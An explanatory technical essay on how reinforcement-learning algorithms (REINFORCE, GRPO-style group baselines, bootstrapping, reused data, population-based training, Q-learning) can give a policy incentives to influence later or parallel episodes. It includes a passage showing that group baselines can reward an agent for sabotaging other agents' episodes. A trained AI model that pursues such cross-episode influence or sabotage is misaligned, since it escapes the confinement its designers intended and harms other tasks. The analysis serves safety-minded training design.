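Sometimes nobody can run a new experiment. A health service, for example, cannot repeat the past ten years with different treatments. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under other policies to estimate how well a policy would perform. Most of its methods assume either that episodes are independent or that the system has settled into a steady state. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) presents a method called OPEN for cases where neither assumption holds.

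Change between episodes can be passive, with only external causes; active, caused by the agent's own past actions; or hybrid, which combines the two. Only active and hybrid change let one episode affect later ones. For example, suppose a robot earns 8 by walking to complete a task and 10 by running, but running wears out its motors and lowers later returns from both. A method built for passive change would treat the decline as external and select running every day, because running earns more on any given day.

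OPEN relies on a strong assumption about how the environment changes. Let Mᵢ be the condition of the environment in episode i, and Jᵢ(π) the expected return of policy π in that condition. If some policy π′ acts in episode i, then

Pr(Jᵢ₊₁(π) | Mᵢ; π′) = Pr(Jᵢ₊₁(π) | Jᵢ(π); π′),

and this rule stays the same over time. In other words, the current performance of π contains everything about the environment that is needed to predict its next performance. Two robots that perform equally well today would violate the assumption if one had a motor that was about to fail. Chandak and colleagues allow a weaker version that uses several past performances instead of one.

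The method then has four steps.

1. It estimates how π would have performed in each past episode. It does this by weighting the logged rewards according to how much more likely π was to take the logged actions. If π runs with probability 0.9 and the logged policy ran with probability 0.3, a day of running gets a weight of 3. The weight for a whole episode, ρᵢ, is the product of these ratios over its actions.
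2. It corrects for the effect of the logged actions on the next episode. If the robot mostly ran, the log shows walking getting worse, but running caused that decline. OPEN therefore multiplies the estimate for episode i + 1 by ρᵢ, which gives an unbiased estimate of how π would have performed there if π had also acted in episode i.
3. It uses regression to learn how performance in one episode predicts performance in the next. Noise in the earlier estimate would pull the slope towards zero, even with unlimited data. OPEN removes this bias by first predicting that estimate from the one before it, a technique that statisticians call instrumental-variable regression.
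4. It forecasts future returns by feeding each predicted performance back in to predict the next.

The final version applies the weights to the regression's squared errors, which reduces the variance. Chandak and colleagues prove that the regression converges to the right answer as data accumulate if their assumptions hold and the relationships are linear.

They tested OPEN in four simulations, with 30 trials for each setting. The toy robot and a car whose engine wears down had active change, a diabetes simulator had passive change, and an air-ambulance service had both. A standard method that ignores change became more biased as the environment changed faster. A method designed for passive change did better, but OPEN generally predicted future returns more accurately than either. OPEN also did better than the passive-change method in the diabetes simulation, which the authors attribute to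 that method's sensitivity to its settings. When change was rapid, OPEN's estimates sometimes varied widely.

That variance would be a serious problem for agents that take many actions per episode. If π is 1.2 times as likely as the logged policy to take each of 50 actions, the episode's weight is about 9,000, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. OPEN also cannot evaluate behaviour that the logged policies almost never showed. It is better suited to forecasting long-run reward in simple systems than to determining whether a language model's episodes affect each other.

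*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) also aims to predict how policies will perform. It credits Chandak and colleagues with introducing the idea of active change, although they take the distinction from an earlier review. It finds that methods relying mainly on recent data become heavily biased when they predict the distant future.

### What a null result leaves open

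A small carryover may exist even when a test finds no significant one. With 1,570 trials per arm and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about ±0.07. The test could easily miss a carryover of 0.05, which would matter if it persisted over thousands of episodes. Effects can also cancel out in the average, such as when a leftover file helps with half the tasks and hinders the rest. The tester should report the margin of error and decide in advance which types of task to examine separately.

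A null result applies only to the earlier behaviours that the tester tried. If neither A nor B ever writes to the disk, comparing them cannot detect a link through the disk. The test should therefore include policies built to leave effects behind, such as one that scatters every part on the tray or one that saves answers wherever its permissions allow. In some trials, a policy built to search for leftovers should run the second episode, because a saved answer makes no difference to an agent that never looks for it. Finding no difference with this pair is much stronger evidence against a link than finding none with two ordinary policies. The tester can also plant a link of known size to confirm that the experiment can detect one.

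Carryover creates an incentive to influence later episodes only if the reward gained later exceeds any reward given up now, as it does in the cooperation test. An experiment with a frozen policy can show that this incentive exists, but it can't show whether training would reveal it, because the learning algorithm isn't running. Finding that out requires a test of the algorithm itself.

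## What policy-gradient training optimises when episodes are linked

Policy-gradient algorithms use recorded episodes to estimate how a small change in θ would alter the expected return, then move θ in the direction that raises it. It is possible to work out on paper whether training with these algorithms would reveal an incentive to influence later episodes. The plain version does not reveal it, which suits a designer who wants confinement but hurts one who wants high long-run reward. Several common changes that make training more efficient do reveal it. The figures below for the cooperation test and the part-sorting robot are original calculations from their reward rules, not published results.

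### The gradient for independent episodes

The expected return is a sum over all possible trajectories, J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ)R(τ), where R(τ) is the return of trajectory τ. Its gradient, written ∇J, lists how fast J changes with each parameter. Differentiating the sum gives

∇J(θ) = Σ ∇p_θ(τ) R(τ).

Nobody can estimate this directly by running the policy, because it is not an average over the trajectories that the policy produces. But ∇p equals p · ∇log p, so

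∇J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) R(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ)].

Baxter and Bartlett (2011), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, trace this trick to work in the 1960s on independent and identically distributed samples. The logarithm turns the product that makes up p_θ(τ) into a sum, in which only the policy's terms contain θ. The rest disappear on differentiation:

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)].

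The score, ∇log π_θ(a | s), points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The algorithm runs some episodes, multiplies each return by the sum of that episode's scores, averages the results and takes a small step in the direction of the average. This is REINFORCE, which Krueger and colleagues used for their plain learners.

The policy-gradient derivation requires that the environment's transition probabilities P and start-state distribution not depend on the policy parameters θ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states that gradients of P never appear because P does not depend on θ. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) states that the derivative can move inside the average over start states because their distribution is independent of θ.

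Within an episode, the policy affects which states come up. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the gradient formula accounts for this without differentiating the distribution of states. It can do so because each action's score is multiplied by a return that includes the later rewards the action helped bring about. That return stops at the end of the episode, so the formula cannot account for effects on the next episode in this way.

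### The missing term

Now suppose the episodes are linked. Let s stand for everything an episode starts with, including any files, wear or scattered parts left over from before. If the policy stays fixed for long enough, these starting conditions settle into a distribution μ_θ, which depends on the policy. Let V_θ(s) be the expected return of an episode that starts in s. The long-run objective is then

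J_long(θ) = Σ μ_θ(s) V_θ(s),

and the product rule gives its gradient two terms:

∇J_long(θ) = Σ μ_θ(s) ∇V_θ(s) + Σ V_θ(s) ∇μ_θ(s).

The first term measures how a change in the policy would improve returns from the starting conditions that now occur, and the second measures how it would bring about better starting conditions. REINFORCE uses the starting conditions the run supplies, which are drawn from μ_θ, and multiplies each episode's scores by that episode's own return. On average, this produces only the first term.

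Baxter and Bartlett describe the same gap in an earlier algorithm for continuing tasks. The algorithm averages the gradient of the discounted reward over the states that occur in the long run. They show that this average is a biased estimate of the gradient of the expected discounted reward, because the long-run distribution of states also depends on the parameters.

In the cooperation test, the parameter p is the probability of cooperating. An episode that starts after cooperation has an expected reward of 1/2 − p/2, and one that starts after defection has −1/2 − p/2. Both fall at a rate of 1/2 as p rises, so the first term is −1/2. Raising p also makes more episodes start after cooperation, where the expected reward is 1 higher, so the second term is +1. The part-sorting robot works the same way if p is the probability of gentle handling.

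| | Cooperation test | Part-sorting robot |
|---|---|---|
| First term, which REINFORCE estimates | −1/2 | −1 |
| Missing term | +1 | +4 |
| Gradient of the long-run objective | +1/2 | +3 |

In both cases the missing term reverses the sign. REINFORCE drives the learner towards always defecting, which earns −1/2 per round, although always cooperating would earn 0. More training data does not help, because the estimator accurately estimates a different quantity. Training settles where the first term is zero, at a policy that is at least locally best for the starting conditions it creates but may not earn the most over the whole run.

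This failure can show up in the reward curve. Krueger and colleagues compute p by passing a single parameter through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. With a step size of 0.1, the average update takes p from 1/2 to 1/10 in about 270 episodes, while the average reward falls from −0.25 to about −0.45. A designer who saw this might look for a bug in the optimiser, even though every update was, on average, a correct step for the per-episode objective.

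### Training as one endless stream

Huang's steady-state analysis, which treats training as an endless stream of steps, gives another way to see where the second term goes. If episodes are independent and the policy is fixed, the gradient of the expected return is

∇J(θ) = (E[T] − 1) · E[Q_θ(s, a) ∇log π_θ(a | s)],

where T is the length of an episode, Q_θ(s, a) is the expected remaining reward in the episode after action a in state s, and the second average runs over all steps in the settled stream except those that end an episode.

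Many implementations drop the factor E[T] − 1 as if it were a constant. Huang tested this on a simulated hopping robot, using a million parallel runs to reduce noise. After 100 updates, the average episode had become seven times as long, and the estimates without the factor were badly off. Dropping the factor distorts only the size of the gradient, whereas dropping the second term of the long-run gradient can reverse its direction.

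Huang differentiates the equation that relates the value of each step to the value of the next, then averages the result over the stream. This leaves, on one side, the gradient of the next episode's return, averaged over all the ways an episode can end. The proof uses independence to simplify this average. Under the homogeneity condition, every ending leads to the same distribution of next episodes, so the average is ∇J. Without that condition, the same algebra still works if the stream settles, but it leaves Σ μ_θ(s)∇V_θ(s), which is the first term again.

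Baxter and Bartlett's algorithm shows how to recover the second term. It keeps a running sum of past scores, called an eligibility trace, and multiplies each new reward by this sum. Older scores shrink at every step by a factor written here as κ. REINFORCE resets the trace to zero at the end of each episode. This loses nothing if the episodes are independent, because actions in one episode then don't affect rewards in later ones.

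If the trace is instead carried across rounds of the cooperation test, each action also gets credit for the next round's reward, weighted by κ. The expected gradient becomes −1/2 + κ, which favours cooperation when κ exceeds 1/2 and approaches the correct long-run value of +1/2 as κ approaches 1. The variance of the estimate also grows as κ approaches 1. Baxter and Bartlett show that the bias is small when 1/(1 − κ) is longer than the time it takes for the system's past to stop affecting it. For a gripper that wears out over thousands of episodes, κ would have to be very close to 1.

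The discount factor can cause a similar omission inside a single episode. If the objective discounts rewards from the start of the episode, the exact gradient multiplies the term for step t by γᵗ. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) finds that without this multiplier, the update reflects how the policy changes the values of states but does not properly account for how it changes which states occur.

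### Whether unexpectedly good episodes reinforce cooperation

Carlsmith raises a natural objection to the claim that plain policy gradients ignore later episodes. In his example, each day's agent can take 1 unit of reward (defect) or give 10 to the next day's agent (cooperate). An episode is therefore worth 10 or 11 after cooperation, and 0 or 1 after defection. If the agent cannot tell which kind of day it is in, its reward will exceed expectations on days that follow cooperation. Carlsmith wonders whether training that strengthens actions in proportion to this excess would more strongly reinforce the policies that lead to such days, at least at first. He leaves the question open.

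They would not, on average. Suppose good and bad days are equally likely and the agent cooperates half the time, so its expected reward is 5.5. The table shows how far each outcome is above or below that.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Good day** | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| **Bad day** | −5.5 | −4.5 |
| **Average** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Carlsmith is right that cooperating on a good day is strongly reinforced, but defecting on a good day is reinforced by 1 more. Yesterday's action made the day good, but the update strengthens today's action, which is no more likely to be cooperation on a good day than on a bad one. The effect of good and bad days on the update therefore cancels out on average, and the advantage of defecting remains.

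The general argument rests on the fact that the average score is zero. The probabilities of all actions always add up to 1, so the changes in them add up to 0:

Σ_a π_θ(a) ∇log π_θ(a) = Σ_a ∇π_θ(a) = ∇1 = 0.

Let H be everything that has happened before the agent acts, including the current θ and the hidden state s. Let b be the baseline, the expected reward that the algorithm subtracts. In an episode with one action, the expected update given H is

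Σ_a π_θ(a) [R(s, a) − b] ∇log π_θ(a) = ∇V_θ(s).

The baseline and any part of the reward that depends only on the hidden state contribute nothing to the expected update, provided that the policy draws its action independently of that state, given θ and whatever it observes, and that the baseline does not depend on the action. The expected update then does not push the policy towards creating good episodes.

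This remains true while θ changes, because the result holds for every possible H, and H already contains both the policy and the starting state. Training may well make a cooperative policy and a good starting state occur together, since the previous policy was probably cooperative too, but this correlation doesn't affect the result.

The good and bad days add noise, which can push a single run towards cooperation by chance. With the sigmoid, a learner that drifts close to p = 1 may stay there for a while, because the average update there is tiny. Krueger and colleagues drew learning rates from the range 0.01 to 1, and their plain learners almost never ended up cooperating.

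A small bug can break the first condition. For example, if rounds run in pairs that share a random seed, the second round repeats the action of the first. In second rounds, cooperating then always earns 0, defecting always earns −1/2, and the expected gradient is +1/2. The argument also doesn't strictly cover methods that rescale or clip an update according to its size, because the multiplier then depends on the action.

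### Baselines computed from linked episodes

The second condition often fails in practice, because many algorithms compute the baseline from the same batch of episodes that they are scoring. Suppose an algorithm collects B consecutive rounds of the cooperation test with a fixed policy and subtracts their average reward from each one. The difference is called the advantage. Cooperating in a round lowers that round's reward by 1/2 and raises the next round's by 1, so it raises the batch average by 1/(2B). The effect of cooperating on its own advantage is therefore

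−1/2 − 1/(2B),

which is −0.5625 for a batch of 8. This holds for every round except the last, whose benefit falls outside the batch. There the effect is −0.4375, and the average over the whole batch is about −0.547.

The leak penalises cooperation further, because helping the next round raises the standard against which the algorithm measures the helper. If the eight rounds were independent, the effect would be −0.4375 in every round. The leak lowers this by 1/8, which is the next round's gain of 1 divided by the batch size.

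This matters for language models because a popular family of training methods, called group-relative methods, works in much the same way. The best known, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. *CoRPO* (2025) describes that average as an estimate of the policy's true expected reward. The estimate is good only if the responses don't affect each other. Even *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026), which analyses a bias in these methods, assumes that the algorithm samples the responses independently.

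That assumption is reasonable for a maths problem that the model answers in text alone, but less safe for a group of coding agents that share a package server. If an agent's action raises the total reward of the others in its group of K by c, its own advantage falls by c/K. In a group of eight, an agent that deletes a file and causes one other agent's reward to drop from 1 to 0 therefore raises its own advantage by 1/8, even if its own reward stays the same. A group baseline can thus give the policy an incentive to sabotage parallel episodes, which defeats both confinement and high long-run reward. Effects on later groups don't create this incentive because they leave the current group's average unchanged.

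These figures leave out a step in the original GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That divisor also depends on the action and on any effect the action had on the other episodes in the group.

A common refinement leaves each response's own reward out of its baseline. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that with K independent responses this only rescales the advantage, since the GRPO advantage is (K − 1)/K times the leave-one-out advantage. The refinement does not correct the error that arises when episodes are linked. In the batch of eight consecutive rounds, the effect of cooperating on the leave-one-out advantage is −0.5 − 1/7, or about −0.64, when the correct value is −0.5. Using a running average of returns from before the round began as the baseline would avoid this error, because the current action cannot change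 that average.

Venkatraman and colleagues state the general rule that a baseline may use extra information if that information is independent of the current action, given what came before. They train what they call a privileged value function, a network that predicts the reward using information hidden from the policy. In a Sudoku task, the network receives the solved grid. In a task about predicting what programs do, it receives the three other responses in the group and their rewards. Both kinds of information improved training, and both satisfy the rule because the grid is fixed and the responses are independent of each other.

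With linked episodes, the same design could remove the learning signal altogether. Suppose the network in the cooperation test receives the next round's reward as an input. That reward is 0 or 1/2 after cooperation and −1 or −1/2 after defection, so it reveals the current action. A well-trained network will use this to predict the current reward, and subtracting the prediction removes the half-point difference that the policy needed to learn from, so the expected update is zero.

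### Bootstrapping across the boundary

Many algorithms do not wait for the full return. They train a critic, a network V that predicts future reward from a state, and use its prediction in place of rewards they have not yet observed. This is called bootstrapping. The basic quantity is the temporal-difference residual,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

which measures how much better things look after one more step.

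In the recorded data, the state that follows the end of an episode belongs to a new episode, so its value must be left out of the calculation. *rl-triton* (2026), which presents fast GPU code for these calculations, states that credit must not pass from one episode to the next in the stored data. If the episodes are independent, breaking this rule mostly adds noise and error that the policy cannot exploit, because its last action doesn't affect how the next episode starts.

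When episodes are linked, the same mistake exposes the policy to the incentive to influence the next episode. If the critic in the cooperation test sees the state and has learned its values accurately, it values a round that starts after cooperation at exactly 1 more than one that starts after defection. If the residual is also computed across the episode boundary, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is −1/2 + γ, so training favours cooperation once γ exceeds 1/2. For the part-sorting robot, the advantage of gentle handling is −1 + 4γ, so training favours it once γ exceeds 1/4. A designer could easily overlook this, because the discount factor should have no effect in a single-step episode and she might leave it at 0.99.

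Hiding the state from the critic is not always enough. Generalised advantage estimation, a widely used method, adds up later residuals with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ at each step. If this sum also crosses the boundary, it directly includes the next round's reward, and the advantage of cooperating is −1/2 + γλ even if the critic predicts the same value for every state. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, that is +0.44.

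Designers sometimes bootstrap at the end of an episode on purpose. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning environments, distinguishes termination from truncation. An episode terminates when it reaches a state from which no further reward is possible. It is truncated when time runs out, and the algorithm then adds the estimated value of the final state. For example, a racing agent should optimise for exactly a set number of laps if the episode terminates after them, but if the episode is truncated there, the agent learns to drive as if the race continued.

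*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applied this to PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, by letting it keep bootstrapping when the environment reset without reaching a terminal state. The aim was to use short episodes to train agents for tasks with no time limit, and some evaluations ran for up to a million steps.

The choice between the two labels therefore helps to set the length of the incentivized episode. If the robot's shift is marked as truncated and the critic's input includes the state of the tray, training will credit the robot for leaving the tray tidy, even if the code never mixes up two episodes. This is useful when the goal is high long-run reward. A designer who wants to confine the incentive to one episode needs to mark the boundary as a termination and check that the code handles it as one. Venkatraman and colleagues avoid bootstrapping by setting λ to 1 and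 scoring each response by its actual final reward. They advise against lower values for language models because an imperfect critic biases the gradient.

### Reused trajectories

The third leak comes from old data. To reduce the number of new episodes they need, some algorithms train on trajectories that earlier versions of the policy produced. Asynchronous training of language models can do this unintentionally, since the policy may have changed by the time a slow response is finished.

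Suppose a buffer holds equal numbers of rounds from two old policies in the cooperation test, one that cooperated 90% of the time and one that cooperated 10%. Each ran for long enough that the distribution of its starting states settled. Most of the cooperation in the buffer comes from the first policy, and so do most of the good starting states, so 82% of the rounds with cooperation began in the good state, but only 18% of those with defection did. Cooperation earned −0.18 on average and defection −0.32. If a policy with p = 1/2 trains on these rounds as if they were its own, its expected gradient is +0.14, and it learns to cooperate. The correlation between cooperation and good starting states appears only when the algorithm pools the two policies' rounds.

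The standard remedy is to multiply each trajectory's contribution by an importance weight, which is the trajectory's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. OPEN uses the same kind of ratio. With exact weights, the gradient in this example returns to −1/2.

Even exact weights leave a subtler bias, which Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues (2026) analyse for ordinary independent episodes in *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence*. The weights are unbiased only if the current parameters θ are statistically independent of the old trajectories, but the algorithm used those trajectories to compute θ. Evaluating θ on them is a little like testing a hypothesis on the observations that suggested it. A second bias can arise when the algorithm weights each trajectory using all the policies in the buffer, including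 ones that did not exist when that trajectory was collected.

The method of Montenegro and colleagues avoids the second bias by design and keeps the first within a proven bound. With full reuse, the number of trajectories needed to bring the squared gradient down to ε grows roughly as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The method also caps the weights to prevent a few trajectories from dominating. It replaces each weight with the harmonic mean of that weight and 1, in which the 1 has weight λ (a different λ from the critic's).

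When episodes are linked, capping the weights restores some of the correlation they were meant to remove. In the example with two old policies, λ = 0.1 gives an expected gradient of about −0.31, which still favours defection but by much less than the correct −0.5. Montenegro and colleagues reduce λ as the number of trajectories grows, which also shrinks this error.

Importance weights also correct only for the policy's choices. In the ratio of two trajectory probabilities, the start-state terms cancel if both policies face the same start-state distribution, as Montenegro and colleagues assume. In a linked run, the terms do not cancel because earlier policies affect where later episodes start, and the old trajectories still reflect the conditions that the old policies created. Suppose a robot's earlier, gentler policy filled the buffer with episodes that began with a tidy tray. If its current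 policy scatters the parts, the robot will mostly learn to handle a tidy tray, which it now rarely sees.

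## Which training algorithms favour influence on later episodes

Policy-gradient algorithms favour influence on later episodes only when something carries over between episodes, such as a shared baseline or old data. Some other training methods favour it by design, even though they score each episode only by its own reward. To tell which kind a method is, it helps to check what it strengthens after a good episode, and whether that also helped create the conditions that made the episode good. The calculations below are original unless attributed to a named work. They use the rewards of the cooperation test and invented figures for the part-sorting robot.

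### A rule that considers only the current episode

In a 2019 online discussion of this problem with fellow AI safety writers Wei Dai and Paul Christiano, Ofer described a simple training rule. The rule replaces all of the model's parameters with random ones after a failed episode and leaves the model unchanged after a success. Each decision depends only on the episode just completed. But given enough time, training should end with a model that succeeds in every episode, if such a model is possible. When episodes are linked, this means a model whose own behaviour keeps later episodes winnable.

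The part-sorting robot shows the effect in numbers. Suppose its chances of completing an episode are as follows.

| | Tidy tray | Scattered tray |
|---|---|---|
| **Rough handling** | 95% | 60% |
| **Gentle handling** | 90% | 50% |

Rough handling is more likely to succeed in either column, but it leaves the tray scattered, while gentle handling leaves it tidy. If random parameters are equally likely to produce a rough policy or a gentle one, a rough policy lasts 2.9 episodes on average and a gentle one lasts 8. Under Ofer's rule, the robot is therefore gentle in 73% of episodes.

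Wei Dai replied that gradient descent should behave differently, because the gradient for a single episode leads away from parameters that do worse in that episode to do better in later ones. Ofer agreed that his own reasoning did not apply to gradient descent.

Wei Dai also wanted a way to recognise such algorithms, since he had needed to simulate Ofer's rule in his head to see what it did. Christiano knew of no mechanical test, but he suggested asking whether the algorithm is more likely to produce a policy if the policy's actions lead to high reward in later episodes. For Ofer's rule the answer is clearly yes, because any policy that lasts must have that property. Christiano saw no obvious mechanism that would favour such policies in ordinary reinforcement learning, though he thought only a proof could settle the matter. He added that most algorithms in common use are known to converge,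 at least roughly, to optimising reward within the episode. This gives less assurance about linked runs, because he described these algorithms as treating each episode's initial conditions as fixed, and in a linked run those conditions are not fixed.

Christiano's question is easier to answer once we know what gets credit for a good episode. After a good episode, REINFORCE makes the action just taken more likely, but that action came too late to affect how the episode began. Ofer's rule keeps or discards the whole policy, which also acted in the previous episode and so helped set up this one.

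Ofer still thought that his argument applied to evolutionary algorithms, which maintain a population of models and copy the better ones. He imagined a parameter that makes a model's predictions change the world so that the next examples are easier to predict. He argued that models with a high value would do better in the next round and leave more copies. Another commenter pointed out that if all the models face the same examples, they all benefit, including those that did nothing to help. Ofer agreed and withdrew the argument. Selection by comparison can favour influence on later episodes only if the benefit goes mainly to the model that produced it, or to its copies. It could therefore favour such influence among robots that each have their own tray, but not among robots that share one.

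### Population-based training

Krueger's team ran the original experiments on this question. In population-based training (PBT), many learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After every T steps, called the interval, an outer loop ranks the learners, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues note that PBT has more control over the result than most methods that tune a learner from outside, because it copies the parameters themselves and does so many times in one run.

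The first of two tests of PBT is a supervised problem, in which the learner only has to make predictions. In each round it predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best prediction within a single round is zero for each. However, if the learner's prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number in the next round is certain to be zero. Raising that prediction to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes the first number's variance, σ², from the error in the next round. Over a long run, this lowers the total error if σ² is greater than 0.25. The second test is the cooperation test, with REINFORCE as the inner loop.

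Without an outer loop, the learners in both tests almost never acted on the incentive to influence later rounds, but they often did when population-based training (PBT) was added. The reward was the same in both cases, and the inner learners were equally myopic. In the cooperation test, Krueger and colleagues used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners and found that cooperation required a sufficiently large population and a short interval between PBT steps.

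Population size matters partly because a single round is a very noisy measure of a policy. PBT ranked the learners only by their reward in the last round of each interval. On average, a learner that cooperates 60% of the time earns 0.1 more per round than one that cooperates 40% of the time, while the standard deviation of one round's reward is about 0.55. A larger population gives the outer loop more chances to find a learner that does unusually well by cooperating. A short interval helps because it gives the inner loop less time to push learners towards defection between rankings.

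Surprisingly, PBT produced cooperation even when T was 1. In that case the outer loop ranks learners on a single round, so it cannot be adding up rewards over a longer span. Krueger and colleagues therefore proposed that two mechanisms contributed, and they tested each with an algorithm that has only that mechanism.

### Selection over a longer span

To isolate the effect of summing reward over more rounds, one experiment replaced PBT with a second copy of REINFORCE as the outer loop. This outer loop adjusted the learners' parameters to raise the total reward of the last T rounds. Learners now cooperated only when T was above 1.

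The reward table explains why. If a learner cooperates slightly more often throughout a block of T rounds, it loses 1/2 per unit of extra cooperation in each round, or T/2 in total. It also improves the start of every round except the first, which gains T − 1. The net gradient, leaving aside what the inner loop does in the meantime, is

(T − 1) − T/2 = T/2 − 1.

This is −1/2 for one round, zero for two, and positive for more than two. At T = 10 it is 4, or 0.4 per round, which is close to the long-run value of 1/2. The outer loop in effect makes the block of T rounds what Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode, regardless of what the designers call an episode.

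Carlsmith gives a larger example, which he admits is unrealistic. A thousand agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, a strategy video game, and learn as they go. The designers then keep the agent that does best in the last game. If an agent can sacrifice reward in earlier games to do better in the last one, this selection creates some pressure to do so, even though each update is based on one game.

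### Correlation between policy and state

PBT with an interval of 1 favours cooperation. A learner that cooperates with probability p in every round usually has the same probability of starting the scored round in the good state, so its expected score is (p − 1)/2, which rises with p. The outer loop therefore rewards cooperators for starting in a good state that their own cooperation produced in the previous round. REINFORCE with T = 1 receives the same rewards but credits them only to the current action.

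Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners, trained without an inner loop, that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so PBT copies it over one of them. In the next round the original defector earns −1/2, because it is now in the bad state it created, and its copy earns 1/2. They say this cycle then repeats, but under their reward table it does not have to. If PBT copies only parameters and leaves each environment as it was, both defectors are in bad states by the third round and earn −1/2. The three remaining cooperators earn 0, and within a few rounds PBT has replaced both defectors.

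This example shows how selection can preserve cooperation, but not how cooperation begins. In a population that always defects, a lone learner that switches to cooperating earns −1 in its first round, less than anyone else, and PBT immediately replaces it. Learners that choose at random avoid this problem because some of them happen to cooperate several times in a row.

### Why Q-learning sometimes cooperates

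Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning with no outer loop to isolate the correlation mechanism. Q-learning estimates the value of each action. With γ set to 0, each estimate is the average reward the agent has received after taking that action. The agent usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but in 10% of rounds it explores by choosing at random. In 3 of the 5 runs shown in the paper, the agent kept cooperating in about 80–90% of rounds.

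Let q be the probability that an action is the same as the one before it, and suppose for now that this is equally true of both actions. Cooperating then earns 0 with probability q and −1 otherwise. Defecting earns −1/2 with probability q and 1/2 otherwise. The estimates approach

Q(C) = q − 1 and Q(D) = 1/2 − q,

so cooperation looks better whenever q is greater than 3/4. No reward from a later round has entered either estimate.

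The correlation between successive actions appears only when the averages pool periods in which the agent preferred different actions. The paper attributes it to the agent's habit of mostly taking its preferred action, but that habit alone can't produce it. If the preferred action never changes, the agent takes it with probability 0.95 in every round, whatever it did in the previous round. Successive actions are then independent, and defection looks better by 1/2.

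| Rounds in the averages | Q(C) | Q(D) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation preferred throughout | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Defection preferred throughout | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| Equal numbers of both | −0.095 | −0.405 |

In the pooled data, q is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Defection is ahead by 0.5 in each period, but cooperation is ahead by 0.31 overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. It happens for the same reason as in the buffer filled by two old policies.

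The reversal also depends on the agent not seeing the state. If it kept separate estimates for rounds that follow cooperation and rounds that follow defection, defection would be ahead by 1/2 in each, and pooling different periods could not change that.

A cooperating run sustains itself in cycles. While the agent prefers cooperation, its rounds mostly start well, so an occasional random defection tends to earn 1/2 and raises Q(D). Eventually Q(D) overtakes Q(C), and the agent switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 once and then mostly −1/2, so Q(D) soon falls and the agent goes back to cooperating. Q(C) barely changes while the agent prefers to defect, because it rarely cooperates then.

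The reported estimates fit this account. In the runs that ended in cooperation, Q(C) and Q(D) were both about −0.07, so the agent's average reward must also have been about −0.07. Since the long-run average is (p − 1)/2, where p is the fraction of rounds in which the agent cooperates, it cooperated in about 86% of rounds. In the other runs, Q(C) was about −0.92 and Q(D) about −0.45, close to the table's values for an agent that always prefers defection.

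This result required a special setup. The experimenters gave the agent an invented memory of having defected after a defection and earned −1/2, and they always started it in the good state. With these steps, 10 of 30 agents mostly cooperated, including the three above, whereas without them the agent always learned to defect. The behaviour persisted when the experimenters lengthened runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, but they have not proved that it lasts forever. The experiment shows that an algorithm that is myopic in theory can still reward influence on later episodes, but not how often this would happen in an ordinary training run.

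### Related results with two learners

Economists have found a similar effect in pricing programs that keep prices high without an agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analyses two Q-learners that play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. Neither program is designed to reward or punish the other, but they can fall into cycles in which they cooperate most of the time. When both cooperate, each learns that cooperation has a high payoff. When one starts to defect regularly, the other soon follows, and both learn that defection has a low payoff. Because they now rarely try cooperation, their outdated high estimates of its value persist and eventually lead both programs to cooperate again.

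Their analysis also shows that an algorithm is vulnerable because it learns more slowly about actions it seldom takes. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the effect disappears if the algorithm updates its estimates of all actions at the same speed. In the cooperation test, a designer could achieve this by computing, after each round, what both actions would have earned from that round's starting state, and updating both estimates. The two averages would then cover the same mix of good and bad starts, and defection would lead by 1/2. This is possible only if the designer can work out the reward for an action the agent did not take.

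More exploration can help as well. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) summarises another result by the same two researchers, who found that when both players explore at the same rate, the cycles appear at moderate rates and vanish above a threshold that depends on the payoffs. The threshold exists because agents that explore more update their old estimates sooner. That reason may also apply to one agent playing against its own past, although the two-player threshold itself does not.

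Starting values matter in the two-player setting too. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) studies a Q-learner that plays against itself and remembers the previous round. If its initial estimates are optimistic enough, it can move from always defecting to a cooperative rule called win-stay, lose-shift, under which a player repeats an action that went well and changes one that went badly. The paper proves this first for learning without exploration, then extends the proof to learners that explore. Because this learner can see the previous round, the result does not depend on a hidden state, which makes it a looser parallel to the cooperation test.

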